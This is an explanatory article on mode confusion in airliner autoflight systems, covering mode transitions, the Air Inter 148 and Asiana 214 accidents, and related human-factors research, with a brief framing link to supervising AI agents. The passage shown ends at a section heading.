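# Mode confusion and automation surprises: what cockpit research found, and what it implies for supervising AI agents

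## Modes, autopilots and the vocabulary of the research

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system is wrong about the system's mode or behaviour. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea largely by studying airliner cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, when pilots were reporting surprises from equipment that was often working as designed. The same problem now arises for people who delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input.

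A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves and how it interprets an input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. A simple example is typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on, so that the right keys produce the wrong characters. Similarly, a driver who has forgotten that cruise control is on may lift her foot from the accelerator and expect the car to keep slowing, but it settles at the set speed. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as joint breakdowns of person and machine, because each one requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

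### The parts of an autoflight system

An airliner has far more settings than a keyboard, spread across several devices. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to control pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and roll (how far the wings bank). The flight director displays the pitch and roll the pilot should fly. As Wiener and Curry explain in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), it does the navigational arithmetic, so the pilot or autopilot only has to follow steering commands. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. These three make up the autoflight system. The flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route, speeds and altitudes, can direct the autopilot and autothrottle through most of a flight.

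Pilots instruct this machinery in two ways, which Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe as levels of automation. At the higher level, the pilot types a sequence of targets into the flight management system, selects its lateral and vertical navigation modes, and lets the aircraft follow the sequence. This suits cruise, where plans seldom change. Near an airport, where a controller may ask for a new heading at any moment, pilots use the lower level, the mode control panel below the windscreen. It has knobs for setting target airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and buttons for the modes that pursue those targets. The aircraft pursues a target set on a knob only if a mode that uses it is active.

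The mode annunciator, a strip of text on each pilot's display, shows what the system is currently doing. In the generic version reproduced in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), the active modes appear in green on the top line. The armed modes, which take over automatically when their conditions are met, appear below them in white. Roll and pitch have separate entries, and the autothrottle usually has its own. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who said in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude.

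### Speed by pitch, or speed by thrust

These modes are not independent of each other, for a reason that comes from the physics of flight. Thrust in excess of drag can make an aeroplane climb or make it accelerate. With thrust T, drag D, weight W, climb angle γ, speed V and gravitational acceleration g:

(T − D) / W = sin γ + (1/g) × dV/dt

The left side is the surplus thrust per unit of weight, and the right side shows how much of it goes into climbing and how much into gaining speed. The last term is zero when the speed is constant, and there are two ways to hold the speed constant.

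One is to leave thrust at a fixed value, such as climb power or idle, and control speed with pitch. The autopilot raises the nose when the aircraft is too fast and lowers it when it is too slow. The surplus thrust at that speed then determines the climb or descent angle, which no one sets directly. For example, an aircraft at idle, with thrust near zero and drag at a fifteenth of its weight (a round figure for illustration), loses a metre of height for every fifteen it travels.

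The other way is to use pitch to follow a path, such as level flight, a chosen vertical speed or the sloping beam that leads to a runway. The autothrottle then holds the speed by keeping thrust equal to D + W sin γ, adjusting it whenever the path or the drag changes.

Pitch cannot hold a speed and follow a path at the same time, so the pitch mode determines what the autothrottle may do. When pitch holds speed, the autothrottle keeps thrust fixed. When pitch follows a path, speed depends on the throttles and is uncontrolled if neither the autothrottle nor a pilot is adjusting them.

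A change in the autothrottle's mode can also change the autopilot's mode. Rosenkrans quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain had set 320 knots in the autothrottle's speed window and may have pulled the knob, on purpose or by accident. Pulling it would have switched the autothrottle from holding an engine setting to holding airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed by pitch, would then have reverted to holding a vertical speed. The autopilot kept increasing the angle at which the wings met the air, to maintain a rate of climb that the engines could not sustain at that altitude.

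### One climb and level-off

A single instruction can change a lot, as an invented flight shows. The example uses the labels from Rosenkrans's generic display. Manufacturers differ in names and details, but the pattern is common. The aircraft is level at 10,000 feet when a controller clears it to 16,000. The pilot dials 16,000 into the altitude window, and nothing happens yet. Then the pilot presses FLC (flight level change).

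| Moment | Pitch mode engaged | Pitch mode armed | Task of pitch | Task of autothrottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 10,000 feet | ALT (altitude hold) | none | hold altitude | hold speed |
| Climbing, after the press of FLC | FLC | ALTS (altitude select) | hold speed | hold climb thrust |
| Close to 16,000 feet | ALTS | none | curve on to the new altitude | hold speed |
| Level at 16,000 feet | ALT | none | hold altitude | hold speed |

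The pilot pressed one button, and the engaged pitch mode changed three times. Control of speed moved from thrust to pitch and back. The second and third changes happened without any crew action at that moment, and a pilot talking to a controller or reading a chart could have missed them. Missing them would not have mattered on this flight, since the aircraft levelled off where the pilot wanted.

### Error, confusion, awareness and surprise

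Writers on the subject use its terms loosely. Rosenkrans, for example, combines two of them as "mode awareness/confusion". The terms are worth distinguishing because one refers to an action, one to a belief, one to a competence and one to an event.

A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken in another. Sarter and Woods give a cockpit counterpart of the caps lock key. On one aircraft, pilots use the same display to enter a descent as either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft flies. A pilot who enters one while the display is set for the other has made a mode error.

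Mode confusion is the mistaken belief itself, whether or not the crew acts on it. The definition that Rosenkrans quotes covers crews who think they are in a different mode from the one in force, and also crews who have a poor mental model, or understanding of how the system works. Crews in the second group can read the annunciator correctly and still be wrong. For example, Boeing's researchers found that some pilots mistakenly believed every vertical navigation mode always takes its altitude targets from the flight plan. A pilot who believes this may name the mode correctly but be wrong about where the aircraft will level off.

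Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of the automation. It means knowing the current mode, what it does and what the system will do next. Anticipation belongs in the definition because an armed mode has been set but has not yet taken effect.

An automation surprise is the moment when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Rosenkrans cites a DC-9 captain's report from February 2007 that shows how this differs from mode error and mode confusion. The aircraft was level at about 34,000 feet when the first officer, cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe, knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. In continuous light turbulence, neither pilot immediately noticed the slow climb. An alert went off at 34,250 feet, and the first officer disconnected the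 autopilot and descended. Nobody had meant to instruct the system, so there was no mode error in the sense of a right action in the wrong mode. The pilots were in mode confusion from the accidental mode change until the alert, when the automation surprise occurred. If the alert had failed, the confusion would have continued without a surprise.

### From word processors to supervised automation

The term "mode error" comes from computer text editing. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) sorted roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended, 200 of them from his own collection. Early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and users often confused the two. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman classed such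 slips as errors in forming an intention. The person misreads the situation but plans and carries out the act properly. In one incident that involved no computer, a man picked up his ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman already mentioned aircraft autopilots, along with digital wristwatches, as devices whose buttons and displays change meaning with the mode. His later article, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, drew principles for system design from the study of such slips.

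A year before Norman's classification appeared, Wiener and Curry had examined how automation changes the pilot's job. They observed that once a machine performs the control task, the operator becomes a monitor and supervisor, and the question becomes whether engineers should automate a function rather than whether they can. Their list of open problems includes several that later research on modes took up, such as whether a system that changes its own configuration should make the change and then inform the operator or wait for the operator to acknowledge it, and whether it should also give the reason. Their first guideline for automated control was that operators should find the system's operation easy to interpret, so that they can detect and diagnose faults.

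Sarter and Woods brought these lines of work together in the early 1990s. They collected pilots' accounts of trouble with the flight management system, watched crews train for highly automated aircraft and ran a simulator study. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) presents the resulting expanded view of mode error. The older concept fitted a word processor, which changed only when its user typed something and let the user work at their own pace. It also fitted early automated systems. They had few modes, a single place on the display could show the current one, and a mistake produced a visible result soon enough for the operator to correct it.

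By 1990, designers of new airliners had provided several modes for a single function and spread the mode indications over several displays. A mode could change because a pilot selected another, because the aircraft had reached a target, or because the system was keeping the aircraft within safe limits. Both pilots could give instructions, so either might not know what the other had set. An instruction could also take longer to have a visible effect. Sarter and Woods mainly blamed designers for adding modes without helping pilots handle the extra mental work.

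Earl Wiener gave that work its best-known description after spending three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reports that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. Sarter and Woods credit him with observing that pilots on automated flight decks most often ask three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", and used it as the title of their 1995 paper.

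The cockpit helps more with some of these questions than with others. A pilot can read the annunciator to see what the system is doing, but the label gives only part of the answer. The armed modes show some upcoming changes, but not all. To work out why the system is doing something, the pilot has to combine the mode with its targets and a mental model of the logic that connects them. Sarter and Woods describe the indications as raw data that the pilot must interpret, which is hardest when the workload is highest.

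### Errors of commission and of omission

According to Sarter and Woods, the main difference between mode errors on simple devices and on autoflight systems is whether the operator has to act before anything goes wrong. A word processor does nothing until its user presses a key, so losing track of the mode causes no harm until the user acts, and the result is an error of commission. An autoflight system carries out long sequences of actions once a pilot has engaged it, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode can also make an error of omission by not intervening when needed.

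Wiener and Curry describe a fatal case from before either concept was in common use. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing gear light failed to come on. The controller sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, under autopilot, while the crew looked into the fault. The captain and first officer took out the bulb fitting and had trouble putting it back. Meanwhile the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow downward spiral. An altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator who saw the descent made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew flew into the ground without ever noticing that they had left their altitude. Wiener and Curry rightly classified the accident as a failure to monitor, but it was also mode confusion, because the crew believed the autopilot was still holding their altitude after it had disengaged.

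They also say that autopilots fail "gracefully", a gentler-sounding term for the underlying hazard. A Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost its autopilot in this way, entered a steep spiral and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

An error of commission can also set up a later error of omission. Sarter and Woods point out that a wrong selection may have no visible effect for a long time, and when the effect appears, the pilot has no recent action to connect it with. On Asiana flight 214, according to the NTSB, the pilot flying moved the thrust levers to idle, the autothrottle changed to a mode in which it does not control airspeed, and the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the observer in the cockpit all failed to notice the change.

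## How an autoflight system changes mode

The crew of Asiana 214 missed one change of autothrottle mode. To expect such a change, a pilot has to know what can cause it. In the 1990s, Asaf Degani and several co-workers studied these causes by describing the structure of modes rather than the psychology of pilots. In *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (1995), Degani, Kirlik and Shafto describe how a system changes mode when a controller, either a person or the machine itself, supplies an input.

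### The next mode as a function

Engineers call a system of this kind a finite-state machine. It is always in one of a limited number of states, and fixed rules determine when it passes from one to another. For an autoflight system, the rules amount to a function:

m′ = f(m, u, x)

Here m′ is the next mode and m is the present one. An airliner has separate modes for roll, pitch and thrust, so m is a list with an entry for each, which Degani and colleagues call a vector. Armed modes and stored targets also belong in m, because they affect what happens next. The pilot's input, u, covers buttons, knobs and thrust levers, and can be "nothing". The aircraft's condition, x, includes its altitude, speed and flap setting. The function f is the logic the designers built in.

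In the second and third changes on the invented climb to 16,000 feet, u was "nothing", and the mode changed because x did.

Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to difficulties with the same three parts of mode awareness, which the function helps to separate. A pilot who misidentifies the current mode has m wrong, while one who cannot predict the next transition has f wrong or has missed a change in x. The third difficulty is understanding how the aircraft behaves in its current mode, which requires another rule that relates the mode and its targets to the aircraft's movements.

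Knowing f perfectly is not always enough. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy night and later forgot it was on. When the traffic sped up, he overrode it with the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. He lifted his foot on a downhill exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing. Just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

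If a driver has switched the cruise control on but has never set a speed, lifting their foot off the accelerator lets the car keep slowing. If they have set a speed and are overriding it, lifting their foot brings back automatic control. The switches were in the same position in both cases, and the car had no indicator light. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not have predicted the outcome from what the car displayed.

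Their conclusion depends on an explicit assumption that a user should not have to remember past actions to know the present state. A driver who remembered setting the speed would have known what was coming. But the assumption is a reasonable standard for design, since one of the researchers forgot doing so after only ten miles of ordinary driving.

In *Modes in human-automation interaction*, Degani and Kirlik (1995) used the same kind of description to find two other structural faults. In one display, two transitions led to the same state, but one matched the layout of the controls and the other depended on the system's internal state. In an automatic flight control system, the machine entered a state by default even though that state did not fit the conditions outside. Later researchers turned descriptions like these into proofs and automated checks.

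### Four kinds of change

The inputs to f can combine in several ways to change a mode, and most of these combinations occurred on Air Inter flight 148. The plane, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night on 20 January 1992. A commission of investigation reconstructed the flight almost second by second in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

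The simplest mode change is one the pilot commands. At 18:07 the aircraft was cruising at about 18,000 feet when a controller cleared it to descend, and the co-pilot selected OPEN DESCENT. This mode sets the engines to idle and uses pitch to hold speed. He announced the mode but not the altitude he had selected, which both pilots also needed to know. On the A320, the mode annunciator draws a box around a new mode's label for ten seconds.

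A pilot who selects a mode may also change a target without meaning to. One A320 button switches the autopilot between steering by heading (where the nose points) and by track (the path over the ground). Suppose a pilot is turning right from north towards a selected track of 90 degrees and presses the button as the heading passes 52 degrees. The autopilot replaces the 90-degree target with a heading of 52 degrees. The aircraft is still turning, so it overshoots the new target and has to bank back. The commission looked for a jolt of this kind in the recorded data and found none, so it concluded that the crew had not pressed the button since starting their last turn.

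Other changes happen automatically when the aircraft meets the condition for an armed mode. At 18:12 flight 148 was descending at 4,800 feet per minute towards 5,000 feet, and the autopilot went into ALT STAR, the A320's altitude capture mode. To anticipate this change, a pilot has to know the selected altitude and roughly when the capture will begin. It begins earlier in a fast descent because the aircraft needs more room to level off. The annunciator shows that the capture is armed. If the system drops an armed capture, the aircraft flies through the selected altitude without levelling off.

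A reversion is harder to anticipate. An aircraft descending in vertical speed mode can gain speed once the engines are at idle, because the autothrottle cannot reduce thrust any further. The A320 limits the speed by abandoning the selected descent rate. With flaps at the setting used on flight 148, the speed limit was 200 knots, and the autopilot would have left vertical speed mode at 204 knots. It would then have entered OPEN DESCENT or OPEN CLIMB, depending on the selected altitude. A crew descending with a higher altitude selected could therefore find the aircraft climbing.

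To predict the mode change, the pilot has to know the threshold, which moves with the flaps, and remember the selected altitude. The A320's speed scale marks the flap limit, but only a pilot who knows the logic would expect the mode to change there. The display shows no armed label beforehand, because the pilot has not armed anything. Flight 148 never reached the threshold. The captain noticed a speed of 192 knots and extended the airbrakes. This also helped keep the aircraft in the mode that was taking it into the mountain. But reversions exist for good reason, as the stall of the Aeromexico DC-10 over Luxembourg showed.

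Finally, a change in one part of the system can force a change in another. When flight 148 began its altitude capture, the autothrottle went into SPEED mode. The autopilot now needed pitch to level off, so the autothrottle had to control speed with thrust. A pilot who knows which modes go together can use one label to check another. The commission did this to rule out OPEN DESCENT, because the autothrottle stayed in SPEED when the final descent began.

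A320 pilots have to get most of this information from the annunciator, because the thrust levers do not move when the autothrottle changes the power. On other aircraft the levers do move, but pilots still need the labels. On Asiana 214, for example, the autothrottle was in a mode called HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were.

European authorities had certified the A320 on condition that the crew could see the active mode and every mode the pilot had armed. A button's position did not count as an indication. This condition rules out the fault in Degani's car, where the driver had only the switches to rely on. In terms of the function, it makes m visible, but the pilot must still remember f and know which change in x will matter.

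### One number, two meanings

Flight 148's final approach involved another coupling, between the A320's modes for steering and its modes for descending. Heading was paired with vertical speed, in feet per minute, and track was paired with flight path angle, in degrees. One button in the middle of the panel switched both modes together, and a single knob some distance to the right set the vertical speed or the flight path angle. The same window displayed 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "33", the kind of near-match that Sarter and Woods described.

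The two settings are far apart. The autopilot calculates its flight path angle from the relation:

tan(angle) = vertical speed / groundspeed

A groundspeed of 150 knots is about 15,190 feet per minute. Multiplying that by the tangent of 3.3 degrees, about 0.0577, gives a descent rate of about 880 feet per minute for a 3.3-degree path. At the same groundspeed, a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute would give a path steeper than 12 degrees. Flight 148 was moving somewhat faster than 150 knots, and the commission put its final path at about 11 degrees.

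The crew had planned to approach from the other end of the runway. When they learned that this would mean a delay, they changed to an approach with a descent slope of 5.5 per cent, which the captain correctly converted to 3.3 degrees in his briefing. The controller then offered headings to shorten the route. Air Inter's procedure was to use track and flight path angle mode before the turn towards the runway, but the captain stayed in heading mode, possibly because it made the controller's instructions easier to follow.

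The turn left the aircraft out of line with the runway. While the captain corrected the heading, the co-pilot extended the flaps and read out how far off course they were. At 18:19:39, at the right distance from the airport, the captain started the descent. The descent settled at 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the mountain less than a minute later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

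The panel made the number easy to misread. The letters naming the active mode were only a third as tall as the digits. The crew could check a selected heading, speed or altitude on the main flight display, but not a selected rate or angle of descent. The flight director's bars didn't reveal the mistake, because they stay centred when the aircraft is following its selected settings. Neither pilot reacted to the other signs, which included a nose-down attitude and an amber vertical speed reading. Both had fewer than 170 hours on the A320 and were concentrating on the sideways correction.

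### How certain the investigators were

The commission found it easier to establish which mode the aircraft was in than why. The aircraft had not recorded which pair of modes was in use, so the commission simulated the descent both ways. In flight path angle mode, the steepest angle the window could hold, 9.9 degrees, would have produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also starts to ease the nose up before it reaches its target, which causes a jolt. With a target of 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode, the jolt would have come at 2,250 feet per minute, compared with about 1,965 in flight path angle mode. The recorded data showed it at about 2,250. The commission concluded that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode.

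They were less sure how 3,300 came to be selected, and said that they could not identify a scenario with certainty. They judged two explanations "quite probable":

- The captain believed that he was in flight path angle mode. He had forgotten to switch, or had forgotten which modes went together, or had pressed an identical button beside the knob that changed the altitude display between feet and metres.
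- The captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" mechanically, because 3.3 was the number from his briefing.

Both explanations describe mode errors. Under the first, the pilot was wrong about which mode was active, and a more prominent label might have corrected him. Under the second, he could have known the mode from its label and still expected a gentle descent.

The remaining possibility was a fault in the panel: either the button failed to switch modes or a value was corrupted on its way to the autopilot. The commission could not exclude this but thought it very improbable, and its frequency estimates support that judgement. From reported incidents, it estimated that crews confused the two modes, and failed to notice for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. It estimated that the corruption fault, which was found in a single unit months after the accident,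 occurred about once in a million hours. Both estimates rest on few cases, and crews probably did not report every confusion.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, describes the selection error as "highly probable". This is a little stronger than the French wording, and it merges two explanations that the investigators kept separate. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the panel's layout and the crash, but it thought the design made some errors more likely, especially under a sudden heavy workload.

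After the accident, Airbus added two zeros to the vertical speed display, so the window now reads "-3300" for a rate and "-3.3" for an angle. The commission had also recommended showing the selected value on the main flight display, and the A320's display does so, according to the FAA. The longer number addresses both likely explanations, since a pilot who dials digits from memory will notice four digits where he expected two.

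### Why there are so many modes

The Boeing researchers' figure of about 25 modes for a typical airliner understates how much a crew has to follow, because roll, pitch and thrust modes are active together. A hypothetical split of 5 thrust, 8 roll and 12 pitch modes would allow 480 combinations. Couplings between modes rule out many of these, but armed modes add more. There can also be more transitions than modes. Cruise control, as Andre and Degani describe it, has five levels of involvement and at least seven ways of moving between them, only one of them automatic.

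Andre and Degani give a general reason for the growth in the number of modes. Each mode is a function that someone wanted, and digital equipment lets a manufacturer add functions without adding a control for each, so the same few knobs and displays serve many purposes. Each function may be useful, but keeping track of the whole set takes attention.

Part of the benefit for an airline is saving fuel. On flight 148, the flight management system set the cruising speed using a cost index, a number Air Inter supplied to express the cost of time relative to the cost of fuel. A mode that keeps the engines at idle during descent also saves fuel, but it cannot hold a precise path, so the aircraft needs other modes for the approach.

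The A320 was the first aircraft to offer flight path angle mode, which is a good example of added precision. In vertical speed mode, the slope changes whenever the groundspeed does. A pilot descending at 3.3 degrees and 170 knots needs about 990 feet per minute. If the aircraft slows to 150 knots at the same descent rate, the slope steepens to about 3.7 degrees, and the aircraft loses about 46 more feet per nautical mile. Flight path angle mode corrects for this automatically, so it was the better mode for the kind of approach flight 148 was making.

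The older pair of modes was useful because controllers usually give instructions as headings, which a pilot in heading mode can dial in directly. Removing either pair would have made some part of the flight harder. But pilots have to practise with a mode before they can rely on it, and Air Inter's crews seldom flew the approaches that flight path angle was meant for. Andre and Degani warn that extra modes can make a product less useful when users cannot tell the modes apart.

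The accident is therefore weak evidence against having both modes, but stronger evidence against displaying them so similarly. Giving each mode its own knob and window would have removed the ambiguity, but doing the same for 25 modes would fill the panel. Airbus kept the shared knob and changed how the digits were displayed.

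## Asiana flight 214: an autothrottle in HOLD

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 291 passengers, struck a seawall short of runway 28L at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The investigators had recordings of the modes and could interview three surviving pilots, whereas the French commission could only infer what flight 148's captain had believed. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces long extracts from it, which give the times of the mode changes to the second.

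The pilot flying was a trainee captain. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flying hours and had been an A320 captain, but had only 33.5 hours in the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain acting as an instructor for the first time. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it. The pilot flying had never done this in a 777 outside a simulator, and he told investigators he felt stressed about it.

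### A descent that drifted high

When a controller cleared the flight for the approach, shortly before 11:22, the pitch mode was FLCH SPD (flight level change speed), Boeing's counterpart of the FLC mode in the invented climb. The autothrottle was in HOLD and was not moving the thrust levers, which was normal for a descent because pitch was holding the speed. The cockpit voice recorder transcript in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013) shows that the pilot monitoring had read both labels aloud two minutes earlier and the pilot flying had answered "check". The crew had therefore seen HOLD on this approach when it was harmless.

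About 14 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was close to the desired 3-degree path. The controller then asked the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until five miles out. The pilot flying dialled in the lower speed. The autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the descent rate fell from about 900 feet per minute to 300. The pilot was slow to notice that the aircraft was drifting above its path.

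At 11:23:57 he changed to vertical speed mode and soon selected a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute. Pitch now controlled the descent rate, so the autothrottle changed automatically from HOLD to SPD (speed) and began holding the airspeed. The pilot monitoring called out the new pitch mode, but neither pilot mentioned the autothrottle.

The new descent rate was too low to regain the path. The pilot monitoring said that they seemed a little high, and the pilot flying selected 1,500 feet per minute. Less than half a minute later he went back to 1,000, although they were still several hundred feet too high.

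Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet above the path at 174 knots. The crew had to lose height and speed together, and had less time to check each other's actions. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later tried the rest of the approach in a simulator and could not settle the aircraft into a steady approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's maximum descent rates. When they started at the same speed but at the correct height, they managed it consistently.

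### From flight level change to HOLD in seven seconds

The pilot flying had already set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, a routine preparation for climbing to that altitude if the crew abandoned the landing. About 40 seconds later, at 11:26:26, the pitch mode changed to flight level change with the aircraft at about 1,550 feet.

William Bramble, an NTSB human performance investigator quoted in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), said the pilot flying expected flight level change mode to reduce thrust and let him descend faster, and had apparently forgotten that the selected altitude was 3,000 feet. This is partly a reconstruction, because the pilot remembered considering the mode's button but not whether he had pressed it.

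The transcript helps explain the mistake. The pilot flying had announced flight level change twice in the previous nine minutes. Both times the selected altitude was below the aircraft, so the aircraft descended. This time the selected altitude was above the aircraft, and he did not announce the mode.

The autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft from 172 knots to the selected 152. The autothrottle went from SPD to THR (thrust), and the levers began to move forward for a climb. About three seconds after the mode change, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back against the autothrottle. The levers reached idle at 11:26:33, and his override switched the autothrottle to HOLD.

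The mode annunciator replaced THR with HOLD and drew a green box around the new label for ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing either change. The pilot monitoring had been waiting for the speed to drop below the limit for the landing flaps. He moved the flap lever at the same moment the other pilot disconnected the autopilot.

Once the autothrottle was in HOLD, any of five events could have taken it out:

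- the aircraft reaches the selected altitude
- a pilot selects another pitch mode or autothrottle mode
- a pilot turns off the switches that arm the autothrottle
- a pilot pushes the thrust past its limit
- the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time.

The aircraft was descending away from the selected altitude of 3,000 feet, so it could not reach it. But the crew came close to meeting the last condition.

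Asiana's pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off, then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. The pilot flying called "flight director off" at 11:26:40, and both pilots later told investigators that they had followed the practice. The recorded data showed that the pilot monitoring had turned off only the other pilot's flight director and left his own on.

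If both flight directors had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have switched to SPD mode and held the 137-knot approach speed the pilot flying had just selected. The crew would have regained automatic speed control without knowing they had lost it. According to the NTSB's board meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

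| Time | Pilot's action | Pitch mode | Autothrottle mode | What the crew said or believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:23:57 | Pilot flying selects vertical speed | V/S | HOLD to SPD | Pilot monitoring calls out "V/S" |
| 11:25:43 | Pilot flying announces 3,000 feet for a missed approach | V/S | SPD | A routine preparation |
| 11:26:26 | Pilot flying selects flight level change | FLCH SPD | SPD to THR | No callout; pilot flying apparently expects a faster descent |
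| 11:26:29 | Pilot flying disconnects autopilot | FLCH SPD, on the flight directors | THR | Pilot monitoring is setting the flaps |
| 11:26:33 | Pilot flying pulls levers to idle | FLCH SPD | THR to HOLD | Pilot flying expects automatic speed control to resume |
| 11:26:43 | Pilot monitoring turns off one flight director | FLCH SPD, on the other flight director | HOLD | Both later say that he cycled both |

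### Seventy seconds at idle

The airplane was still in FLCH SPD, a mode that uses pitch to hold the speed. With the autopilot off, the pilot flying had to control pitch himself. His flight director, which would have shown him the pitch to fly, was off, and he was using pitch to get back to the path. Neither he nor the autothrottle was controlling speed.

For a while, the speed seemed normal. The aircraft passed 1,000 feet at 151 knots, still slowing towards the selected 137. It was descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the observer called out "sink rate". At 500 feet it was flying at exactly 137 knots and was only slightly above the glide path. The crew's procedures required them to abandon the landing and climb away, known as a go-around, if the approach was not stable by this height. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the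 path, and its engines were at 24 per cent of their rated fan speed instead of about 56. The crew continued, and the pilot monitoring announced that they were on the glide path.

The speed could not stay at 137 for long. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, the aircraft had lost 14 knots in 20 seconds while descending at an angle of about 6 degrees. The equation given earlier for thrust, climb and acceleration then gives a rough figure for the missing thrust:

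(T − D) / W ≈ −0.10 − 0.04 = −0.14

With the engines at idle, drag exceeded thrust by about 14 per cent of the aircraft's weight, ignoring wind, so the aircraft could hold a constant speed only if it descended at about 8 degrees. The path to the runway was 3 degrees, so the aircraft had to lose speed as the pilot flying raised the nose to follow it.

Lights beside the runway showed the crew their height relative to the glide path, with more lights turning red as the plane got lower. The pilot flying saw three reds and feared that a fourth would mean failing his training flight. He raised the nose further. At about 200 feet, the pilot monitoring noticed that the speed was around 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. A caution chime sounded at 124 feet, with the speed at 114 knots and 11 seconds left before impact. The pilot monitoring pushed the thrust levers forward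 about four seconds later. The speed fell to 103 knots before it began to recover, and the tail hit the seawall.

Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the NTSB's investigation, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. No one added thrust until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots.

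### Why the autothrottle did not wake up

The 777 has a feature, which pilots call autothrottle wake-up, for when a crew lets the speed get too low. It engages the autothrottle automatically when the airspeed has been below a threshold for one second. With the landing flaps set, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference landing speed. The reference speed on this flight was 132 knots, so the threshold was 124 knots.

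The recorded speed was 130 knots at 11:27:24 and 122 knots at 11:27:31. If it fell steadily, it passed 124 knots at about 11:27:29, more than 20 seconds before impact. The NTSB's tests indicated that a go-around started 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall. The comparison is inexact because wake-up restores the selected speed and does not start a go-around. But if wake-up had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added thrust early enough to prevent the crash.

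The autothrottle did not wake up at low speed because it was already engaged. In HOLD, the system removes power from the motors that move the thrust levers, so thrust depends on where the pilot leaves the levers. Informa Markets points out that, oddly, an autothrottle the crew had disconnected completely would have woken up at low speed, while one still connected but in HOLD would not.

Boeing had a sensible reason for HOLD, because pilots need to be able to override automation easily. On older models, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects that the pilot is moving the levers, stops controlling the thrust and displays the change. Leaving the thrust alone is also normally safe in flight level change, but it can be unsafe if the pilot takes over pitch as well and uses it for something other than holding speed.

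The pilot flying understood the system differently. He told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and that after a manual override it would resume control when he let go of the levers. He thought it did not matter whether he had pressed flight level change, because he was flying manually and the autothrottle was "always working". He also expected it to apply go-around thrust at minimum speed, similar to a protection he knew from the A320. His expectations broadly fit SPD mode, so pulling the levers back and releasing them was a mode error in the sense used here.

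Training had reinforced his belief that automatic speed control would come back. The simulator session demonstrated wake-up but not the exception, and he told investigators he was "astonished" that the aircraft could protect itself in this way. Earlier in the approach, HOLD had also changed to SPD by itself when he selected vertical speed, and nothing on the flight had yet contradicted his belief.

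A more noticeable HOLD label might therefore not have been enough, because a pilot who believes the autothrottle is always working could read the label and still expect more thrust.

### Other pilots who expected it to work

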